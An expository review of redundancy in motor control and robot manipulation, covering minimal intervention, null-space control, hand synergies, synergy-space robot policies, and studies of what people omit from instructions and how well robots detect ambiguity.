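*Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis* criticises methods of this kind because their results depend on the coordinates used to measure posture. The ratio for the three-link arm has the same problem. When the links vary independently, the ratio is 1 if one records the direction of each link. The same movements give a ratio of 3 if one records the angle of each joint relative to the previous link, and a researcher unaware of this would wrongly report coordination.

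Mangalam and Stergiou raise a different objection. They simulated a three-joint arm under several kinds of noise, with 200 repetitions for each. Noise that was random from moment to moment and noise that drifted slowly gave statistically indistinguishable ratios. A high ratio therefore can't show whether the nervous system actively corrected errors or the limb's mechanics produced the pattern passively. This matters less to someone giving an instruction, because variation at the elbow is equally harmless whichever process caused it.

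### Why a good controller leaves some errors alone

Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, argue that the best controller corrects a deviation from its average movement only when the deviation interferes with the task. Every correction takes effort and can introduce new errors, because noise in the motor system grows with the size of the command. Correcting a harmless deviation has no benefit to offset these drawbacks.

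Suppose two hands have to meet, and it doesn't matter where. If both drift two centimetres to the right, they still meet, so moving them back would waste effort. If only the left hand drifts two centimetres, it leaves a gap to close. When effort grows with the square of the distance, moving each hand one centimetre takes less effort (1² + 1² = 2) than moving the left hand back alone (2² = 4), so it is better to move both hands even though only the left one drifted.

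To state the principle generally, Todorov and Jordan use the optimal cost-to-go, v*(x, t). This is the lowest expected cost of completing the task when the body is in state x at time t. A deviation Δx from the average state x̄ is redundant if

v*(x̄ + Δx, t) − v*(x̄, t) = 0

The definition also covers the middle of a movement, when simple geometry doesn't help. When the hand is halfway to a cup, some postures make it harder to arrive than others, even though none of them puts the hand at the cup. For a broad class of systems with effort costs and command-dependent noise, Todorov and Jordan show that the optimal command is proportional to the slope of v*, weighted by what the commands can affect, so the controller does nothing where the slope is zero.

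In a simulation of the meeting task, two point masses started 20 centimetres apart, under noisy control and with feedback delayed by 50 milliseconds. They stopped close together every time, but the meeting place varied widely between trials. When the task was instead to stop with their midpoint at zero, the midpoint became steady and the distance between the masses varied. Both tasks used the same type of controller, so changing the goal was enough to change which dimension was free to vary.

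Adding detail to an instruction can make performance worse. Engineers often replace a goal with one desired trajectory and have the machine follow it. Todorov and Jordan prove that when an optimal controller gives less weight to the original task and more to other objectives, such as staying on a set path, the expected cost on the original task can't fall and will generally rise. Telling a waiter exactly which path the tray must take may therefore lead to more spills, if the waiter tries to follow it. The extra detail is worth having only when the path itself matters, for instance because a child is sitting beside it.

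People follow the principle only in part, because they still control the dimensions that a task leaves free, though more weakly. In *Task-dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* (2018), vibration gave people the illusion that an arm muscle was longer than it was, and they corrected their reach accordingly. When the target was wide, so that a sideways error was less likely to cause a miss, the corrections were 34 to 37 percent smaller than for a narrow target. Part of the remaining correction may be a fast reflex that doesn't depend on the task. People may also correct because the hand must stop at the target, and removing sideways speed early takes less effort than removing it late.

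### One requirement, one dimension

How much freedom remains depends on how many independent requirements the task imposes. *Feasibility Theory Reconciles and Informs Alternative Approaches to Neuromuscular Control* (Cohn, Szedlák and colleagues, 2018) calculates this for a model of the index finger pressing on something without moving. Seven muscles drive the finger, each with an activation between 0 (off) and 1 (maximum), so a complete command is a point in a seven-dimensional cube.

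The task is to push with a chosen force in the direction the finger points. That gives four equations: the force in this direction must have the chosen size, and the forces in the two other directions and the twisting force at the fingertip must all be zero. Each equation removes one dimension, which leaves a three-dimensional set of valid activations that Cohn and colleagues call the feasible activation space.

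The set of muscle activations that work gets smaller as the push gets harder. In the model, the largest possible force is 28.81 newtons, about the weight of three litres of water, and only one combination of activations produces it. The finger still has as many muscles and the task still has the same four equations, but the limits on muscle strength rule out every other combination. Similarly, the three-link arm has only one solution, a straight arm, when its tip has to be 3L from the base. So a description that can safely leave the details open for a light mug within easy reach may leave hardly any details to choose for a heavy mug at arm's length.

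The same arithmetic applies to postures. Pointing a fingertip at a spot fixes three numbers, so an arm with seven degrees of freedom has four left over. *Learning and transfer of complex motor skills in virtual reality* (2019) adds the case of pointing anywhere on a line, where the task itself has many solutions and each of those has many postures. For the mug, leaving aside special postures such as a fully straight arm, the count goes like this:

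| Exact requirement on a seven-joint arm | Numbers fixed | Dimensions left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fingertip anywhere on a given line | 2 | 5 |
| Fingertip at a given point | 3 | 4 |
| Mug at a given point and upright | 5 | 2 |
| Mug at a given point, upright, handle facing a given way | 6 | 1 |

Requirements in ordinary speech are seldom exact. "Within ten degrees of upright" narrows the range of acceptable angles without removing a dimension, so the acceptable set has some width. That width is essential because a policy that picked commands at random would have no chance of satisfying an exact equation, even one with infinitely many solutions, just as a dart has no chance of landing on a line of zero thickness. Redundancy makes some dimensions irrelevant, but it doesn't make the relevant ones easier to get right.

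If the requirements allow some tolerance, the number of bits needed to specify them depends on how many there are and how tight they are, as it did for the action chunk. Instructing a body with 244 degrees of freedom therefore takes no more words than instructing one with seven, as long as the same things matter and the extra joints don't make bad results more likely.

The count also assumes that someone can say what the requirements are, and they usually can't be restated as a separate range for each muscle or joint. Cohn and colleagues point out that in a finger with three muscles and one equation, the valid activations form a flat polygon with no volume, but the smallest box enclosing it can be nearly as large as the cube of all possible activations. Each muscle may then take almost any value on its own, even though almost all combinations fail. A sentence about the result ("press straight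 ahead") describes the valid set far better than a list of limits for the parts. People also don't use the whole valid set. Mulla and Keir (2023), in *Neuromuscular control*, conclude from a review of experiments that muscle activity occupies only a small part of what is theoretically possible.

### The elbow and the bystander

Suppose now that the three-link arm is holding a lamp, and its instruction is "hold the lamp still". The second link always points straight up and the third always points the opposite way to the first. The first and third links then cancel out, whatever the direction φ₁ of the first:

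x = L(cos φ₁ + 0 − cos φ₁) = 0

y = L(sin φ₁ + 1 − sin φ₁) = L

The lamp stays at (0, L) while the first elbow, at (L cos φ₁, L sin φ₁), can travel round a full circle of radius L. The second elbow travels round a circle of the same size centred on the lamp. With 50-centimetre links, each elbow can cover more than three metres without moving the lamp. A real arm would need its links mounted side by side so they could pass one another, and a base high enough to clear the floor.

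In an empty room, this redundancy is helpful because the instruction doesn't need to specify the elbow's position, and any value of φ₁ will do. But if a person then stands to the right of the base, where the arm would hit them over a quarter of the circle, a controller that chooses φ₁ at random will produce an unacceptable posture one time in four. This happens even though the arm and the instruction are unchanged and every posture on the circle still keeps the lamp perfectly still.

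A dimension is therefore free only relative to a list of what matters. For "hold the lamp still", the list has two entries, x and y, so the elbow's position is in the null space. Adding "don't hit anyone" rules out part of the elbow's circle. Grip force is similar. *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables* gives the example of squeezing an object harder without moving it. The extra force does no harm to a stoneware mug, but it can crush a paper cup.

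People keep track of where obstacles are while they move. In *Online updating of obstacle positions when intercepting a virtual target* (2023), participants reached for a target among obstacles that jumped unpredictably, and they adjusted the reach to take account of the obstacles' latest positions. They did so after only a short delay, which suggests that the updating is largely automatic. For this reason, a speaker who tells a person to "hold the lamp still" can leave out the bystander, and may not notice the omission.

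Robot engineers make deliberate use of the null space. A common control rule for a redundant arm is

q̇ = J⁺ẋ + (I − J⁺J)z

Here q̇ is the vector of joint velocities, ẋ is the desired tip velocity, and J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Jacobian, which gives the smallest joint velocities that produce ẋ. The vector z contains joint velocities that serve a secondary goal, such as keeping the joints away from their limits or the elbow away from an obstacle. The factor (I − J⁺J) removes the part of z that would change the tip's velocity.

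Suppose the three-link arm is in its square posture, the lamp is at rest, and the secondary goal is to turn the first link away from the person on the right at 10 degrees per second. That motion alone would move the lamp. The rule instead turns the first and third links at five degrees per second each, so the elbow moves away more slowly and the lamp stays in place. If the movement continues past vertical, the arm ends up as a mirror image of the original square, on the side where nobody is standing.

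The rule does this only if an engineer, or a system that can recognise people, has put the bystander into z. It also gives the tip's movement priority over any goal in z, so the arm will keep the lamp still even if avoiding the person requires moving the lamp. That ranking may be sensible when z protects a joint from wear, but it should be reversed when z protects a person.

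## Synergies: how few dimensions natural movement uses

Redundancy lets an instruction ignore the dimensions that don't affect the result, but many of a hand's dimensions do affect it. Closing the fingers round a mug moves about 20 joints, and most combinations of joint angles would miss the mug or knock it over. People pick up mugs without thinking about these joints, and their fingers mostly bend together. Joints or muscles that vary together form a synergy. If every natural hand posture were a mixture of two or three synergies, an instruction would need to specify only two or three numbers.

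Some researchers define "synergy" more strictly. *Neural bases of hand synergies* (Santello, Baud-Bovy and Jörntell, 2013) quotes a definition in which the parts must also compensate for one another's errors. Uncontrolled manifold analysis tests for this kind of coordination, but most studies of hand posture test only whether the joints vary together.

### Principal component analysis

The usual test is principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of joint angles that vary most. It has five steps:

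1. Record each posture as a list of joint angles. With 15 angles, a posture is a point in a 15-dimensional space.
2. Subtract the average posture from every recording, leaving only the deviations.
3. Find the direction in which the points are most spread out. This is the first component, and it amounts to a recipe such as "bend all the fingers a lot and the thumb a little".
4. Find the direction with the most remaining spread, at right angles to the components already found, and repeat until there are as many components as angles.
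5. Divide the variance along each component by the total variance to get its share.

Using two components, one can approximate a posture θ as

θ ≈ θ̄ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂

where θ̄ is the average posture, v₁ and v₂ are the components, and c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of each. The approximation replaces 15 numbers with two.

Suppose a glove measures only two angles, at the knuckles of the index and middle fingers. Each angle has a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The total variance is 400 + 400 = 800. The first component bends both fingers equally and has a variance of 760, or 95 percent of the total. The second bends one finger while straightening the other and accounts for the remaining 5 percent. Someone who kept only the first component would describe both fingers with one number and lose the difference between them, which has a standard deviation of about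 nine degrees.

### Two components for 57 objects

In 1998, Santello, Flanders and Soechting asked people to shape their hands as if to grasp 57 imagined objects. Two components explained more than 80 percent of the variance in 15 joint angles, according to *Analysis of hand synergies in healthy subjects during bimanual manipulation* (Jarrassé, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2014). Santello and colleagues used imagined objects because a real object pushes the fingers into shape on contact, and they wanted to study the posture that the brain plans. When they later used real objects, they found more components.

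Jarrassé and colleagues had ten people pass nine real objects from one hand to the other. One component accounted for 70 percent of the variance in posture and the next for 18 percent, and four together exceeded 95 percent. But the figure for two components depends heavily on the activity, as these results show:

| Activity | Variance in the first two components |
| --- | --- |
| Reaching for and grasping columns | about 99% |
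| Passing nine objects between the hands | 88% |
| Shaping the hand for 57 imagined objects | over 80% |
| Exploring objects by touch | about 70% |
| Grasping with position, shape and size all varied | under 65% |
| Everyday life | 60% |

Most of these figures come from a comparison in *Quantitative Investigation of Hand Grasp Functionality*. Analysing everyone's postures together gave its figure of under 65 percent, while analysing each person separately gave 79 percent. The everyday figure comes from a portable recording system. Zaaimi, Dean and Baker (2017), in *Different contributions of primary motor cortex, reticular formation, and spinal cord*, report that it took ten of a possible 19 components to explain 95 percent of the variance in those recordings. They suggest that two components may have dominated in 1998 because the set of laboratory tasks was narrow.

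West and Hogan (2025), in *Kinematic hand synergies differ between reach-and-grasp and functional object manipulation*, found that using objects generally required more synergies than grasping them. They recorded seven people picking up scissors, a screwdriver, zip ties and bundles of wires, and then installing the wires on a mock electrical cabinet. The largest synergies were fairly similar in the two activities, but the smaller the synergy, the more it differed.

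### The last one percent

*Unexpected complexity of everyday manual behaviors* (Yan, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the small components are just noise. Cameras tracked markers on the hands of eight people as they grasped 25 objects in 30 different ways. Three of them, who knew American Sign Language, also made signs. Three to five components explained 80 percent of the variance, and eight to 11 explained 95 percent, much as in earlier work. The ten largest components of grasping also explained about 85 percent of the variance in signing, so the main patterns of hand movement carry over between two very different activities.

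Yan and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify the object or sign from the hand's movement, and removed the components one by one, starting with the largest. The classifier still did far better than chance when the remaining components accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance. The analysis covered only movement before contact, so the objects couldn't have pushed the fingers into position.

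Variance is a poor measure of how much a movement matters because it depends only on how far the joints move. Suppose that, across many objects, the closing of the fingers has a standard deviation of 30 degrees and a fine adjustment of one knuckle has a standard deviation of two degrees. The variances are 900 and 4, so the adjustment accounts for 0.4 percent of the total. But if the fingertip is eight centimetres from the knuckle, two degrees moves it nearly three millimetres, which can be enough to dent a paper cup rather than just hold it.

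One objection is that noise could carry information about the object. People may let errors build up in directions that don't affect the task, as the minimal intervention principle predicts, and those directions may differ between a banana and a roll of tape. A classifier could then recognise the object from its pattern of errors. To test this, Yan and colleagues simulated hands whose real signal had only ten dimensions and added noise that depended on the object. On the small components of this simulated data, the classifier only slightly beat chance, and its accuracy fell much faster than on the real data as they removed components. Repeated grasps of one object were almost uncorrelated along the small components in the simulation, whereas real hands followed similar paths each time.

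Another objection is that the postures may lie on a curved surface of few dimensions. Points along a shallow arc need only one number each, their distance along the arc, but principal component analysis uses straight lines and so finds two components. The smaller component has little variance but still carries information, because it reflects the curve. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two methods that can follow curves, Isomap and nonlinear principal component analysis. Neither described the postures in fewer dimensions than ordinary principal component analysis. With all three methods, the classifier was right more than half the time even without the 20 leading dimensions, whereas guessing among 30 grasps would succeed about 3 percent of the time. Yan and colleagues concede that both curve-following methods might miss some other kind of curved surface.

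These tests make it very likely that the small components are systematic, but they don't show that a grasp would fail without them. The small components weren't essential even for identifying objects, since the classifier could also do that from a handful of the largest components. The hand might adjust to each object in ways that don't affect whether it picks the object up. Testing this would require removing the small components and seeing whether the hand can still pick up the object.

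### Nerves or tendons

A similar dispute concerns muscles. The muscle synergy hypothesis holds that the nervous system stores a few patterns of muscle activation and mixes them to produce movements. Alessandro, Delis and colleagues (2013), in *Muscle synergies in neuroscience and robotics*, write one version as

u(t) = a₁(t)w₁ + a₂(t)w₂ + … + aₖ(t)wₖ

Here u(t) is the activation of all the muscles at time t, each w is a fixed pattern of relative activation across muscles, and each a(t) is how strongly the nervous system drives that pattern. Having fewer patterns than muscles reduces the number of dimensions to control.

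Much of the evidence comes from frogs. A few such patterns reproduced many of the reflex movements of a frog's hind leg, and stimulating the spinal cord directly produced very similar patterns. Santello and colleagues report that magnetic stimulation of a person's motor cortex can produce finger movements like those the person makes when grasping imagined objects.

However, mechanics can produce the same correlations. Zaaimi and colleagues describe an experiment in which motors pulled the tendons of a dead hand to move its index finger. The controller imposed no synergies, but the finger could do the task only if certain tendons worked together, so a standard analysis would have found synergies anyway. When living people pressed with the index finger, their muscle activity fitted flexible control of individual muscles better than control of fixed groups.

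Zaaimi and colleagues propose a compromise in which the brainstem supplies coarse synergies and the cortex and spinal cord refine them. They stimulated all three regions in monkeys and tried to reconstruct the animals' natural arm and hand activity from the muscle patterns each region produced. The brainstem patterns gave a rough match with the least activation, but they could not reproduce 56 percent of the natural activity, compared with 50 percent for the cortex and 52 percent for the spinal cord. Santello and colleagues point out that people can partly override the usual coupling between fingers when a task requires it, so anatomy can't be the whole explanation.

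A person following an instruction benefits from these patterns whatever their origin. A robot hand with a separate motor for each joint has neither the tendons nor the brainstem, so it has to get its synergies from data.

Alessandro and colleagues point out that researchers usually judge a set of synergies by how much of the recorded variance it reproduces, which doesn't guarantee that a body driven by those synergies would do the task. Roboticists have to check that it would, because their robot has to pick up the object. The criticism also applies to postures.

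### Robot hands in a synergy space

A policy that acts in a synergy space outputs a few coordinates instead of an angle for every joint, and a decoder turns the coordinates into joint angles. In the linear version, the decoder scales each principal component by its coordinate and adds the results to the average posture. In the learned version, the decoder is usually half of a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The first network compresses recorded postures into a few numbers, and the second, the decoder, rebuilds the postures from them. Training also keeps the numbers in a compact region, so that most points in it decode to plausible postures.

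*Task-oriented grasping for dexterous robots using postural synergies and reinforcement learning* (Dimou, Santos Victor and Moreno, 2024) compared direct control of the joints with linear and learned synergy spaces, both derived from 2,596 human grasps. A simulated robot had to pick up a hammer, a flashlight or a light bulb, either to use it or to hand it over. It learned through reinforcement learning, by trying random variations in its actions and adopting those that scored well. In 5,000 test runs, the robot lifted the object 66 percent of the time with direct joint control, 71 percent with the linear space and 83 percent with the learned space.

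With the learned space, one coordinate gave 59 percent success, two gave 83, three gave 68, four gave 84 and five gave 81. Dimou and colleagues attribute the dip at three to an experimental artefact, which is plausible. But the dip is almost as large as the 17-point advantage over direct joint control, and each policy had only two training runs, so the ranking is uncertain. The experiment still shows that two coordinates can be enough to shape a hand for lifting these three objects.

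A synergy space could help in two ways. It limits the postures the hand can adopt, and it makes the random trials during training more coordinated. Gupta, Lum and colleagues (2026), in *EigenDEXplore*, separated these effects by comparing four arrangements: direct joint control, synergies alone, synergies plus a correction for each joint, and direct joint control with synergies only in the random trials. In the last arrangement, the joint targets during training are

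q = a + n + Eᵀm

where a is the policy's own command for every joint, n is a random nudge to each joint separately, m is a random nudge to each synergy, and Eᵀ spreads the synergy nudges across the joints. After training, the robot simply executes a, and the synergies are no longer needed.

The synergies came from 100,000 hours of first-person video. For a hand with 22 joints, nine components captured 90 percent of the variance. The robot had to move tools through a series of target positions and was scored on how many it reached in a row. At first it only had to come within six centimetres and 50 degrees of each target, and synergies alone beat direct joint control. The advantage faded as the tolerance tightened towards one centimetre and eight degrees. By the end of the longer training, direct control with synergies in the random trials reached 14.1 targets in a row, synergies plus corrections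 12.0, and plain joint control 4.9. These figures come from one run per method, since each took about a week. On a real robot, the policy that had used synergies in its trials also did better, completing 82 percent of the planned tool movements on average, against 33 percent for plain joint control.

Turning a cube in the hand was harder still with synergies alone. With ten synergies for a 16-joint hand, the policy performed poorly, probably because the task needs finger positions that are rare in human recordings. The dimensions outside the synergy space vary little in everyday human movement, but the robot needed them to turn the cube. The posture studies did not test whether tasks depend on these dimensions.

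The human patterns themselves also matter. In a separate test on planning movements, random combinations of joints with the same variances did worse than independent nudges to each joint.

*LUCID* (Gupta, Shi and Yuan, 2026) trains a policy that commands a set of synergies and also adjusts each joint separately for movements the synergies can't express. The policy first relied on the synergies to find natural-looking grasps, then learned to refine individual joints. A version without the synergies had a much larger space to search and earned lower rewards.

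### A hand codec for a VLA

The same idea can shorten the commands that an instruction-following policy outputs. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, built a codec (an encoder and decoder) that compresses the 20 joint commands of a robot hand into nine numbers per time step. It works on a whole action chunk at once, so it can capture patterns in time as well as posture. For two arms and two hands, the command shrinks from 54 numbers to 32. A VLA trained on the compressed commands imitated demonstrations about as well as one trained on all 54.

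The larger benefit came when the robot improved by trial and error. Zhu and colleagues froze the VLA and trained a small network to adjust its output, either in the compressed space or joint by joint. With the same amount of practice, adjustments in the compressed space raised success at passing a marker between the hands from 70 to 100 percent, and at rotating it in one hand from 50 to 100 percent. Joint-by-joint adjustments reached 80 percent at passing and 50 percent at rotating. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

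Nine numbers were enough for rotating a marker, whereas synergies alone did badly at turning a cube. The tasks and methods differ in many ways, but the training data is a likely reason for the contrast. Zhu and colleagues' codec learned from about 38 million frames of remote-controlled robot movement per hand, along with human video and 200 demonstrations of each task, so it could already produce the unusual finger movements that a marker requires. A small space works if it contains the movements the task needs, which can't be judged from the number of dimensions alone.

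The pretrained VLA accepted at most 32 numbers per command, and the arms needed 14, which left nine for each hand. The codec's accuracy kept improving with more numbers, so nine is not a fixed property of the hand.

### Coordinates without names

Synergies improve a policy's prior. If more of the movements a hand would make anyway are workable grasps, P(G) in the bits formula is larger and the sentence has to supply fewer bits. A limited repertoire of movements is enough to raise P(G), even in a space of many dimensions, and Yan and colleagues suggest that the hand has such a repertoire. They also note that the hand may be a special case, since other parts of the body move in fewer dimensions.

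But a speaker can't use the coordinates directly. Puang, Ceola and colleagues (2025), in *PCHands*, extracted shared synergies from 17 hands and grippers, including a model of the human hand. The first component opened and closed all of them, which is easy to put into words. In Jarrassé and colleagues' data, the third component mostly spread the fingers and the fourth mostly moved the thumb, which a speaker can describe with some effort. The nine numbers of a learned codec have no everyday names, so if a robot's grip is slightly wrong along the seventh, a speaker has no ordinary words for the correction.

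People get round this by naming a whole posture. "Hold it like a pen" sets every coordinate at once if the listener already associates the phrase with a particular grip. A space with fewer dimensions therefore makes instructions easier to give only if the policy has learned which phrases correspond to which parts of that space.

A natural movement can also be unacceptable. Opening and closing the hand is a single dimension, but closing it too far crushes a paper cup. Zhu and colleagues' codec leaves the 14 arm joints uncompressed, so it doesn't prevent an arm from carrying a mug over a laptop.

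Dimou and colleagues also trained a version of their synergy policy without telling it which kind of object it was picking up. It lifted the object 82 percent of the time, almost as often as the version that was told, but even when instructed to use the object, it gripped nearer the place suited to handing it over. For a hammer, that means gripping nearer the head when the task is to drive a nail.

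## What people leave out of physical instructions

People leave most of what they want out of an instruction, usually with good reason. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in a conversation assume both sides are cooperating. One maxim that follows is to give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Grice compared this to helping someone mend a car. If they need four screws, the helper should hand over four, rather than two or six. Saying too much can also mislead. If someone asks for the coffee to be put next to the laptop "without pouring it on the floor", the listener may wonder whether it was spilled before.

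On this view, a speaker who leaves something out is asking for the usual thing. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to kitchen robots in *AmbiK*. They argue that a robot making a salad shouldn't ask whether to wash the vegetables, because people generally wash them. A user who prefers them unwashed has to say so.

John Searle, in *The Background of Meaning* (1980), argued that some omissions are unavoidable. "Cut the grass" and "cut the cake" use the same verb in the same literal sense, but someone who runs a lawnmower over the cake or stabs the lawn with a knife hasn't done what they were told. The difference comes from a background of shared practices concerning lawns and cakes. Searle thought that a speaker couldn't solve this by adding the background to the sentence, because the added words would need a background too. "Cut the cake into slices with a knife" doesn't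 rule out horizontal slices. If Searle is right, the satisfaction set depends on shared practice, so the listener will always have to infer some of what is meant, though a longer sentence can reduce how much.

### 750 instructions for 15 tasks

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured how much people leave out. Fifty college students who had never worked with robots watched videos of a simulated arm doing 15 tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, stacking blocks in a set order or tidying up toys. The students had to work out what the robot's user wanted, then write what they would naturally say to someone helping them with the same task. Xu and Wu chose a human listener because people may speak more literally to a machine.

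The 750 instructions were scored by dividing each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination. Putting a banana and an apple into a bowl is two events. An instruction can name a component directly, refer to it indirectly so that the listener has to work it out from the scene, or omit it. Coverage is the share of components that the instruction mentions, directly or indirectly, and groundedness is the share that it names directly. Decomposition is the number of separate manipulations in the instruction divided by the number of events in the task.

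Suppose someone says "put all the fruit in the bowl" about a banana, an apple and a pear. Coverage is 1, because the sentence gives an action, an object and a destination for all three events. Groundedness is 6/9, since the listener must look to see which objects are fruit. Decomposition is 1/3, because one phrase covers three movements.

| Events in the task | Words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
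| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Two | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Three or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The longest tasks had at least three times as many events as the shortest, but the students used only 1.7 times as many words. They still mentioned most of the content but stopped listing the steps. A decomposition of 0.21 means roughly one phrase for every five movements.

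People left out details selectively. When the events had nothing in common that would allow a shorter description, 63 percent of the instructions listed them one by one, compared with 12 percent when a rule such as "all the black objects" covered them. When the task had an obvious purpose, such as clearing a work surface, 55 percent of the instructions gave the purpose and left the listener to work out the steps.

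All three measures cover only actions, objects and destinations. An instruction can score 1 on each without mentioning path, speed, tilt or grip force, so these figures greatly understate how much of the motion people leave unspecified.

### What the omissions cost a robot

Xu and Wu then gave instructions of each kind to robot policies on 120 simulated tasks, with ten runs for each pairing of task and instruction. A language model wrote the instructions to match the forms people had used. When 20 other participants saw a human instruction next to a generated one, they picked out the human one 52.8 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

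The best of the policies was π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. These are its results when the instruction dealt with each event separately:

| What the instruction gives | Success | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action, object and destination, all named directly | 38.0% | – |
| The same, but the robot must identify the object and destination from the scene | 35.2% | 2.8 |
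| Only the outcome | 33.5% | 4.5 |
| Only the action, with no object or destination | 26.9% | 11.1 |
| Only an intent, with direct references | 22.8% | 15.2 |
| Only an intent, with no references | 18.8% | 19.3 |

"The banana should be in the bowl" describes an outcome and leaves out the action, which is easy to infer. An intent, such as "I want the objects sorted by color," is harder to follow because the policy has to work out the goal before the movements.

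People increasingly use shorthand for long tasks, but the three policies in the study handle it badly. On the 56 tasks with several events, π0.5 succeeded 23.5 percent of the time when the instruction listed every step. Its success rate fell by 7.6 percentage points when the instruction grouped several objects under one verb, and by 10.4 when it used a collective phrase such as "all the yellow objects". Across the three policies, success fell by 4.4 to 5.2 points for each event that the instruction didn't list separately, about as much as for a missing action, object or destination.

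Oddly, π0.5 kept half its successes when the instruction named no action, object or destination. The scene may make the task obvious, as when a banana lies beside an empty bowl. Or the policy may not depend much on the words. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that π0.5 also completed 31.6 percent of runs on one set of tasks with a null prompt.

Even with complete instructions, the policy failed 62 percent of the time. Xu and Wu use "execution gap" for the part of this failure that depends on how the policy receives a complete instruction. On tasks with several events, giving the same commands one at a time instead of all at once raised the success rate of a second VLA, π0-FAST, from 8.2 to 19.5 percent. Moving the arm back to its starting posture between commands added a further 11.8 percentage points for π0.5. Neither change adds information about the task. They probably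 help because the training recordings mostly pair one short command with an arm in a familiar posture.

The simulator detected when each step was complete, but a real robot would have to judge this from its cameras, so separate commands may help less in a real kitchen. For now, robots' lack of skill causes more of these failures than incomplete instructions do. That should change as policies improve, because a robot that can carry out any request will fail mainly when it misunderstands what was asked.

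Robots can also have trouble when speakers omit only what a person wouldn't need. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed details that three annotators agreed were redundant, such as "from the fridge" in "take the cup from the fridge". In simulation, success fell by an average of eight percentage points across six agents, several built on models as old as GPT-4o. A real robot arm succeeded in five trials out of ten when told to "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table", and in one out of ten when told to "put the earphones on the table". Ten trials are too few to settle much, and mentioning the cubes may have helped the robot find the earphones. But the simulated results show why Grice's maxim is difficult to apply to robots. The right amount of information depends on the listener, and people used to talking to each other have had almost no practice judging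 what a robot needs to hear.

### Kinds of omission

An omission matters most when the robot can't fill it correctly by itself. The main kinds differ in where the missing information can come from:

| What is missing | Example | Where the robot could get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referent | "The cup", when there are several | The speaker, or clues in the scene |
| Destination | "Put the mug away" | The speaker, or the cupboard with the other mugs |
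| Action | "Deal with the cup" | The speaker |
| Preference | Coffee in "a mug", when one is glass and one ceramic | The speaker |
| Common sense | Toasting bread, with no mention of the toaster | General knowledge |
| Safety | Heating food on "a plate", when only some plates are microwave-safe | General knowledge, or the speaker if in doubt |

Ivanova and colleagues used language models to help write 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, each with a clear version and an ambiguous one. Because different kinds of ambiguity call for different behaviour, they sorted the ambiguous versions by the knowledge that would resolve them: preferences (42 percent), common sense (42.5 percent) and safety (15.5 percent). A good robot should always ask about preferences and seldom about common sense. It may ask a fairly obvious question about safety, because a wrong guess does more harm.

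*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorts instructions by which part is unclear. Its dataset contains about 22,000 instructions for 703 scanned indoor scenes, and slightly more than half are ambiguous. Of the ambiguous instructions, 46 percent fit several objects of the same type, as "the chair" does in a dining room. Another 19 percent depend on a vague adjective ("the large chair"), 15 percent depend on where the viewer stands ("to the left of"), and the remaining 20 percent have an unclear verb. These proportions reflect how the researchers built the dataset, so they don't show how often each problem occurs in ordinary speech.

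Neither dataset has a category for path, speed or force. Ivanova and colleagues mention that a cook can add a sauce slowly or abruptly, but they sort such cases, like all the others, by the knowledge required.

### How often robots notice

People often notice that an instruction is incomplete and ask for clarification. Ivanova and colleagues cite an estimate that clarifications make up about 4 percent of spontaneous conversation but 11 percent of exchanges in which one person follows another's instructions.

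Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, tested how well people and models recognise questions that a household robot should decline to answer. They first had 50 people watch videos of homes and write 500 questions, and judged that 32.4 percent of these lacked context needed for an answer. In a larger test, people recognised 91 percent of such questions, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 43 percent. When a description fitted several objects, as "the white cabinet" does in a kitchen with two, people caught 89 percent of cases and no model caught more than 11 percent.

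In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as they stood, each with a photograph of the scene. The best model held back 39.0 percent of the time, and a Google model built for planning robot actions did so 16.5 percent of the time. On average, the models held back in 41.3 percent of cases where the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but in only 2.6 percent of cases where several objects fitted the description. GPT 5.4's most common failure was to choose one of the possible targets without asking. The model held back less often when it had more room to reason, perhaps because it used the extra reasoning to find a way to act.

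Telling the Google model in its prompt that it could abstain, and when, raised its abstention rate from 18.2 to 90.8 percent on a sample of 1,000 instructions. This suggests that the model could already recognise many of the problems but defaulted to producing a plan whatever the instruction. However, the benchmark contains only instructions that warrant abstention, so a robot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

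Ding and colleagues included clear instructions in their dataset, which revealed that some models were biased towards one answer. One video model flagged 90 percent of the cases with several matching objects but accepted only 21 percent of the clear instructions. Another flagged 3 percent of those cases and accepted 98 percent of the clear instructions. After training on examples from the dataset, ten existing models reached 77 to 83 percent accuracy, and a system that first gathers views of each candidate object reached 85 percent. These figures are probably optimistic, because Ding and colleagues removed borderline cases by keeping only instructions on which three annotators agreed.

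### Asking only when more than one action survives

A robot that asks about everything is tiresome, and one that never asks will sometimes bring the wrong cup. In 2023, Ren and colleagues proposed a method, KnowNo, for choosing when to ask. It rests on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. It works like this, drawing on the account in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026):

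1. A language model reads the instruction and a list of the visible objects, and proposes several actions.
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right, which gives a probability for each.
3. Before the robot goes into use, its developers run these two steps on a set of situations for which they know the right action. Each situation gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action.
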